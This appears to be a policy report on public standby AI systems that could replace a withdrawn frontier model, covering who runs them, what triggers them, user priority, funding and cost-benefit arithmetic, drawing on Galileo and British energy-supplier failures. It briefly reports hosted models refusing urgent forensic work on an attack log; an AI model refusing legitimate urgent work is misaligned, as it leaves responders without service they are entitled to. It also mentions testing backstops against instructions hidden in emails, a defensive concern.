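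The largest companies would probably benefit most, because the government would identify the most important AI companies and give them priority for resources and protection. It could also help them get supplies and building permits faster. Smaller developers might have to meet the same security standards with less help. Still, the money would not be wasted, because a bank that uses a well-protected lab is less likely to need a backstop.

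Designating AI as critical infrastructure could make officials more reluctant to stop a dangerous model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and almost any AI shutdown would then be a disruption. A tested replacement would make it easier to decide to shut a model down.

The new lead agency could add a replacement requirement without another law by writing continuity into its resilience standards. For example, it could ask the largest labs to show that customers can move essential work to another developer's model within a set time. The DARPA grants could also pay for tools that make such moves easier. Hospitals would still need money for the second model, and ARI's proposal doesn't provide that money.

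## Who would run a backstop, when it would start, and who would pay

If a regulator tells a hospital to have a replacement AI system ready, someone still has to own the machines, decide when to switch them on, and pay for them in the years when nobody needs them. These arrangements vary widely across the incidents, systems and proposals below. The standby levels are this report's judgements, because few of the people involved use those terms.

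| Case or proposal | Function served | Capability | Standby level | Independence | Who controls and funds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 for Fable 5's users | Everyday work | One step below the lost model | Hot | None from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| GLM-5.2 at Hugging Face | Reading an attack log | Several months behind the best | Cold, with chips at hand | From the hosted models that refused | Hugging Face |
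| The Pentagon's replacements for Claude | Office work and military planning | Frontier | Hot for chat, cold for Maven | From Anthropic, not from other American labs | Private labs, paid by the Pentagon |
| Apertus in Ticino | Official translation | Weak in general, strong at translation | Warm | From any outside host, not from Nvidia | The canton, using a model that Swiss public money paid for |
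| Public AI Inference Utility | Chat for the public | Small Apertus model | Hot, capacity unknown | From any single government | A non-profit with donated computing power |
| Lux | Science, possibly federal offices | Could run GLM-5.2 or OLMo | None yet | From the labs, not from AMD | Department of Energy and AMD |
| Sitaraman and Pascal's public system | Government work | Strong enough to compete | Not specified | From the labs, not from chip makers | Federal government |
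| Manhattan Institute's release schedule | Whatever users can run themselves | Near the frontier | Cold | From the lab, after download | Labs supply weights, users pay for the rest |
| Airbus for AI | Commercial and public services | Open models first, frontier later | Not specified | From American labs, not American chips | Member organisations and governments |
| Belfield's partnership | A shared model for allies | Frontier | Not specified | From any one company, not from Washington | Mainly the US government, with allies and companies |

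The replacements that worked in the two emergencies of summer 2026, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, were not built for emergencies, but users could start them without asking anyone. Almost everything in the table depends on American chips, and none of the proposals specifies a guaranteed amount of capacity for users or which official would switch the system on.

The biggest difference is in what users need. Office staff want an ordinary model within minutes, while a forensic team wants an unfiltered one within hours and can manage without the very best. Capability costs the most, but a lack of it rarely caused delays. The Pentagon had excellent models to choose from and still took seven months, because the software around the model was the hard part.

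A backstop therefore needs an operator with its own tested copy of a model, a way to start that doesn't depend on the failing lab, an agreed order for serving users, work that can easily be moved to it, and steady funding. Because nobody has published a complete design, much of what follows is inference from these cases and two older arrangements, Europe's satellite navigation system and Britain's rules for replacing a bankrupt energy supplier.

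### Who should run it

A ministry has money and legal powers, and can order other departments to take part. But the same ministry may have ordered the lab to stop. The US Commerce Department, for example, would have had to withdraw Fable 5 and then decide who deserved help. Ministries can also be slow, as Europe learned with Galileo.

The EU developed Galileo so that Europeans would not have to rely entirely on the American GPS (ITPro, *Europe’s Galileo satellite system crippled by days-long outage*). In July 2019 Galileo itself failed for about a week. De Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’* reports that an independent review blamed mishandled or badly installed equipment during an upgrade on the ground. The disruption affected Galileo's control centres in both Italy and Germany, according to the German aerospace centre, DLR (2019).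 Gutierrez's *Brussels View* quotes a European Commission spokesperson who said that the usual redundancy between the centres was unavailable during the upgrade.

Confusion about who was in charge made the Galileo outage worse. According to a source in Hansens's *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board*, the agency running the service had to call the European Space Agency, which then asked the Commission for permission to act. Only the Commission could speak to the press. The signals failed at about 1 a.m. on 11 July. Going by the dates in the European GNSS Agency's *Galileo Initial Services have now been restored* (2019), users were warned of possible problems nearly 14 hours later and told of an outage only on the evening of 13 July. The inquiry board wanted the agency running the service to have "full autonomy and authority" over it. Thierry Breton,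 the commissioner who took over afterwards, admitted that "we lacked the precision to know who was doing what", according to Hansens's *Thierry Breton intends to put governance of Galileo programme back in order*.

An arm's-length public body, with its own budget and a board whose members serve fixed terms, could avoid much of this. Its duty manager could start the backstop and tell users without waiting for a minister. But a legislature would have to create the body, which takes time, and it may struggle to hire engineers on public pay.

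A university consortium already has some of those engineers. The Swiss universities trained a complete model, and they would be good at choosing and testing new models. But their team changes often, their supercomputer has other users, and researchers don't usually work night shifts.

Contracted non-profits could start sooner and serve people in several countries. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, already runs a service. A contract could require it to publish its capacity and outages, and could penalize it for missing targets. A non-profit might still run out of money, so a government should not rely on just one.

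The best arrangement is probably for an arm's-length body to hold the money, decide when to start the backstop, and hire two operators, perhaps a university computing centre and a non-profit, to keep complete copies at different sites. The operators would upgrade one site at a time and keep the old version running at the other until the new one had proved reliable.

Their contracts should also limit how long the service can be down. berthub.eu's *The July Galileo Outage* points out that Galileo could be down for 6.9 days in any 30 and still meet its minimum performance levels. That is 77% availability, which would be useless for an emergency line.

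Galileo is a poor guide to the cost of an AI backstop, because a satellite can serve another million receivers at no extra cost, whereas every request to a model uses chip time. Many receivers use several navigation systems at once, so during the outage they could carry on with GPS, the system Europe had wanted Galileo to back up. Gutierrez thinks smartphone users may not have noticed anything. AI users could get similar protection by sending some of their daily work to a second model, but they would have to pay for it.

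### What would start it

When an energy company fails in Britain, the regulator, Ofgem, can appoint another at short notice to take on its customers as the "supplier of last resort". The National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022) reports that 29 suppliers failed between July 2021 and May 2022, after gas prices rose sharply. Ofgem moved nearly 2.4 million customers from 28 of them to new suppliers. Almost nobody lost power. Fewer than 100 households with prepayment meters told the charity Citizens Advice that they had been cut off.

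Ofgem's *Guidance on supplier of last resort and energy supply company administration orders* (2016) sets out the steps for replacing a failed energy supplier. Ofgem can revoke a company's licence with 24 hours' notice if, for example, the company goes into administration. It usually lets a court decide whether a company can pay its debts. It hears the company's views within a time limit that depends on the urgency. It has to publish its reasons but can keep confidential details in an annex. Other suppliers typically get four to six hours to explain how they would handle the extra customers. Ofgem prefers volunteers but can compel a supplier to take the role if this would not seriously harm the supplier's existing customers.

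The new supplier takes over the moment the old one loses its licence, so there is no gap. Ofgem's direction lasts at most six months, and customers can leave without a fee.

Britain also has a fallback for cases in which no other supplier can take on a failed company's customers. Bulb Energy had about 1.6 million customers when it collapsed in November 2021, and a court appointed administrators to keep it running with government money. The UK government has described this procedure as "a backstop" to the supplier of last resort. AI could have the same two layers. A rival lab already has a working model and staff, so it would be the cheapest replacement if only one lab failed. The public system would take over if rivals lacked capacity, refused the work, or were subject to the same order.

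The comparison fails in two ways. First, a court can establish that a company is insolvent, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Fable 5 had a serious flaw. Second, the failed energy companies were mainly retailers, so the power stations and cables kept working and customers got the same electricity. A lab's customers lose the model itself, and a replacement model may answer the same request differently.

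The operator of an AI backstop could avoid the dispute about flaws by asking only whether people had lost a service they needed. It could accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- test requests from several networks that have failed for, say, 30 minutes
- a public notice or order withdrawing the model
- a statement from a verified responder that hosted models have refused urgent work

The duty manager could then declare a failure and release the shared chips. An organisation with its own copy could start at any time. The lab's confirmation would be useful but not essential, because a lab may learn of a failure late, as OpenAI did in July.

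The power to start the backstop should be separate from the power to stop a lab's model. It makes sense to require much less evidence to start the backstop, because a false alarm would take researchers a few hours on borrowed chips, while wrongly stopping a popular model could disrupt millions of people.

Early warning would help too. Ofgem tries to alert other suppliers before a failure. In September 2025 it told Tomato Energy that the company was breaking liquidity rules, and in October it proposed a £1.5 million fine. Tomato Energy went into administration in November. US officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before ordering it to, and they could have told a backstop operator in confidence when they made that request.

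### Who comes first, and when it ends

When a public system receives more requests than it can run at once, its operator should serve users in an order agreed beforehand. Emergency lines and hospitals would come first, followed by payments and benefits, then other public offices, and finally the public. If the system could run 6,400 requests at once and its registered users sent 9,600, cutting everyone by a third would slow an ambulance service as much as a press office. Each organisation would have a limit, and the operator would admit them gradually to avoid overwhelming the system. Nationality shouldn't decide a hospital's place in the queue, as it partly did when the US government restored Mythos 5.

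Forensic teams need a separate queue because they would use a model without the usual filters. The operator should check their identities before any emergency and give them a sealed workspace without internet access.

Appeals have to be quick. An organisation that thought it was in the wrong group could appeal to a second duty manager, who would have two hours to answer. In the meantime, the operator could provide a limited service for low-risk work, such as translating letters. It shouldn't provide the unfiltered model while an appeal is pending, since an attacker could apply and appeal too. An independent panel could review the decisions after the emergency and publish its findings.

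The operator also needs a rule for ending the emergency. It could do so once the original model had worked normally for a week and essential users had tested switching back. If the lab never restored the model, the declaration would expire after 30 days unless the operator renewed it and published its reasons. Labs would have to announce immediately that service had resumed, unlike OpenAI, which delayed announcing its October restart of training.

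### Commitments filed in advance

These rules would work only if the people involved knew about them before the emergency. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the labs' safety policies focus on preventing failures and neglect how organisations should respond together when prevention fails. As a result, organisations may have crucial conversations for the first time during the crisis.

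Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, which an independent panel with rotating members would choose. Labs, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, and could restrict access to sensitive ones.

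The registry would suit a standby model well, though Mengesha doesn't propose one. Suppose a lab files a promise to notify the operator within an hour of withdrawing a model. A cloud company promises 500 chips within two hours, and three hospital groups each file a plan that requires 300 of them. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but together they need 900 chips, 400 more than the company promised. The authority would notice the shortfall while there was still time to find more chips.

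Filing a plan is easy, so Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans, for example with access to public computing power. Mengesha also suggests bonds that an organisation would forfeit if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met. The bond would have to cover actions the organisation could take even under a government order, such as notifying the operator and helping customers export their data.

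Clear conditions may also make organisations more willing to contribute. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to jointly invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, investment collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

Mengesha warns that organisations might register impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, that a complete set of plans could create false confidence, and that companies or officials might influence which crises the plans cover. A minimal registry would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis. A country could set that up long before agreeing on who would own the chips.

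### Moving the work, and practising

A transfer can easily go wrong even when the basic service continues, as happened in Britain. Network companies there knew where the failed suppliers' meters were, but only the suppliers held the billing details. The National Audit Office reports that customers waited for refunds and sometimes lost plans that let them repay debts gradually, partly because data arrived slowly.

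An AI customer could have the same trouble if the lab holds its past conversations or its adjustments to a model. Each essential user should therefore keep its own copy of its instructions, the documents the model searches, the definitions of the model's tools, and a few hundred old cases with the right answers. The old cases are especially valuable because testing a replacement on them would show within an hour whether it was good enough. The records of who may see what also have to move, or a nurse could be locked out of her own patients' files.

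Users usually can't transfer adjustments from a closed model to another model, because the adjustments work only with the original model's weights. The hospital could keep the examples it used to make the adjustments and use them to adapt the replacement model in advance.

Drills should cover users with unusual needs or setups. The households that lost power in Britain had prepayment meters, and an AI drill could include people who use speech, rare languages or old software. Some drills should come without warning, and all should include switching back to the original system. Twelve successful drills in a row would be encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Sending a small share of real work to the backstop every day would provide much more evidence.

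The backstop also needs its own safety tests before a crisis, including tests of whether it obeys instructions hidden in an email. The operator should test the model with and without filters, since the forensic team would use it unfiltered. Someone other than the company that built the test environment should check that the environment is sealed. In an emergency, the operator should use only versions that have already passed these tests, even if a newer release looks better.

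### How to stop a government from abusing or starving it

A government that can both stop a private model and decide who gets access to the public one has great power over anyone who needs AI. It could give critics lower priority or read what they ask. This is a plausible worry in the United States, where a federal court has found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

The best protection is for important users to hold their own copies. For the shared system, a law could set the order in which users are served and let courts review any departure from it. The operator should keep as few records of requests as security allows, and investigators should need a warrant to see them. Newspapers and opposition parties would still be wise not to rely on the shared system alone.

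A backstop is probably more likely to be neglected than abused. Ofgem began consulting on tighter financial rules for energy suppliers in 2018 but did not apply them to existing suppliers until January 2021, months before the wave of supplier failures. The National Audit Office concluded that Ofgem had failed to imagine a long period of volatile prices. Mengesha expects similar neglect in AI because the benefits of standby capacity are spread widely while a few organisations bear the cost, and because warning systems decay without continuous funding.

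Regular users would make the system harder to cut. Galileo has many of them, but the European Court of Auditors' *Use of EU space services needs an extra boost* (2021) still found that the EU had not done enough to get full value from its space programmes, on which it had spent around €18 billion. A model kept unused in reserve would have much less support.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying funding and renewal to periodic reports on outcomes. For a backstop, those reports could include the results of drills. But a bad result shouldn't automatically reduce the budget, since a system that fails its drills may need more money. Replacing the contractor might be fairer.

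### Budgets, levies, fees and donations

Public budgets are the natural way to pay for something that benefits everyone, including people who would never subscribe, but they are also the easiest funding to cut.

A levy on labs wouldn't depend on the annual budget. Britain funds its energy suppliers of last resort in a similar way, although households end up paying through their bills. The National Audit Office put the cost of the 28 supplier failures at about £2.7 billion, which is £94 per customer across the country, or more than £1,100 for each customer who changed supplier. Most of the money covered energy that cost more than companies could charge under the price cap.

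The British levy has had two problems. It was slow to pay, and a replacement supplier usually waited about 15 months for its first payment. Ofgem shortened the wait during the crisis, but an AI operator would still need cash in hand. The levy also let some owners escape the consequences of their risks. When a supplier failed, its contracts to buy cheap energy could be sold to pay its creditors and perhaps its shareholders, while everyone else paid for new energy. Ofgem (2025) has since introduced a rule that the failed company's remaining assets go first towards the cost of moving its customers.

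An annual levy on every large lab, based on its sales, would be better than charging whichever lab caused the emergency. Labs that help customers move and do well in drills would get a discount. Energy suppliers don't choose to go bankrupt, but a lab may choose to withdraw a dangerous model, and a large bill for doing so would encourage it to wait. At a rate of 0.1%, sales of $14.4 billion would raise $14.4 million. If a government ordered a withdrawal that later proved unjustified, the government should pay the extra costs itself.

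Hospitals and banks that paid user fees would have a contractual right to capacity, which is more useful in an exit plan than a general promise. But the organisations least able to pay may also be the ones with no other replacement. One solution is to charge banks the full cost and use public money to cover hospitals and emergency services. Donated computing power is good for tests and drills, but it can't count towards guaranteed capacity because donors can withdraw it too easily.

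Bulb shows that a government can sometimes recover the cost of an emergency later. Supporting the company had cost taxpayers an estimated £3.02 billion by January 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy*. Octopus Energy bought the business and agreed to repay nearly £3 billion, which The Independent's *Octopus Energy to repay £3bn of taxpayer money used for Bulb takeover* says would leave about £6 million uncovered. This was partly luck, as BBC News' *Octopus to repay £3bn to taxpayers for Bulb rescue* attributes the smaller final bill to a fall in wholesale energy prices.

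An AI backstop would be less likely to recover its costs than Britain's replacement suppliers were. Those suppliers were already in business, so the scheme cost little between failures, and they kept many of the customers they gained. An AI operator has to pay for chips before anything goes wrong, and if the lab's model returns after 18 days, most users will go back to it.

### When standby is worth the money

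A simple test compares the yearly cost of a backstop with the losses it would prevent. Standby pays if

yearly cost < λ × D × L × r

where λ is the number of failures a year, D is how many days each one lasts, L is the loss per day, and r is the share of that loss the backstop would prevent. Take some invented figures: a failure every five years (λ = 0.2) that lasts 18 days and costs $10 million a day, with a backstop that prevents 40% of the loss. The limit is 0.2 × 18 × $10 million × 0.4 = $14.4 million a year.

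The 40% could come from a backstop that can do half of the lost work, starts successfully nine times out of ten, and takes two of the 18 days to start: 0.5 × 0.9 × 16/18 = 0.4. Starting immediately would raise the limit from $14.4 million to $16.2 million. If the backstop still took two days to start but its model could do three quarters of the work, the limit would be $21.6 million. The better model would therefore be worth having if it added less than $7.2 million a year to the cost.

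The test also shows why labs won't build enough standby capacity on their own. If a lab lost $1 million a day in sales while its customers lost $10 million, the lab would have reason to spend at most $1.44 million a year on standby capacity. The rest of the benefit would go to its customers, who have no say in its budget.

A backstop is harder to justify for a single agency. An agency with 10,000 staff might need 128 chips, which would cost about $2.2 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Ten engineers at $200,000 each would add $2 million. With the same failure rate, duration and share prevented, the backstop would pay for itself only if an outage cost the agency more than about $2.9 million a day, or $290 per employee, and few agencies depend on AI that heavily yet.

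Sharing the chips with other agencies would help less than it seems, because they would all need them on the same day if a model were withdrawn. Using the chips for routine work would help more. If that work covered three quarters of the cost, the loss needed to justify the rest would fall to about $74 per employee per day, a much more plausible figure.

These calculations are very sensitive to L. Most of Fable 5's users probably lost little each day because they had a good substitute. A failure that took out every American lab would be rarer but cause far larger losses, so averaging the two would hide the main reason for having a backstop. A hospital also can't easily estimate the monetary value of avoiding a delayed diagnosis. It might do better to set a maximum interruption, as British banks must, and find the cheapest way to stay within it.

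The cost of a backstop should also include the harm it might do. If it had a 1% chance each year of a failure costing $100 million, that would add $1 million to its expected yearly cost. A weaker model that stayed offline between emergencies might carry less risk, but its operator would have less evidence that it worked.
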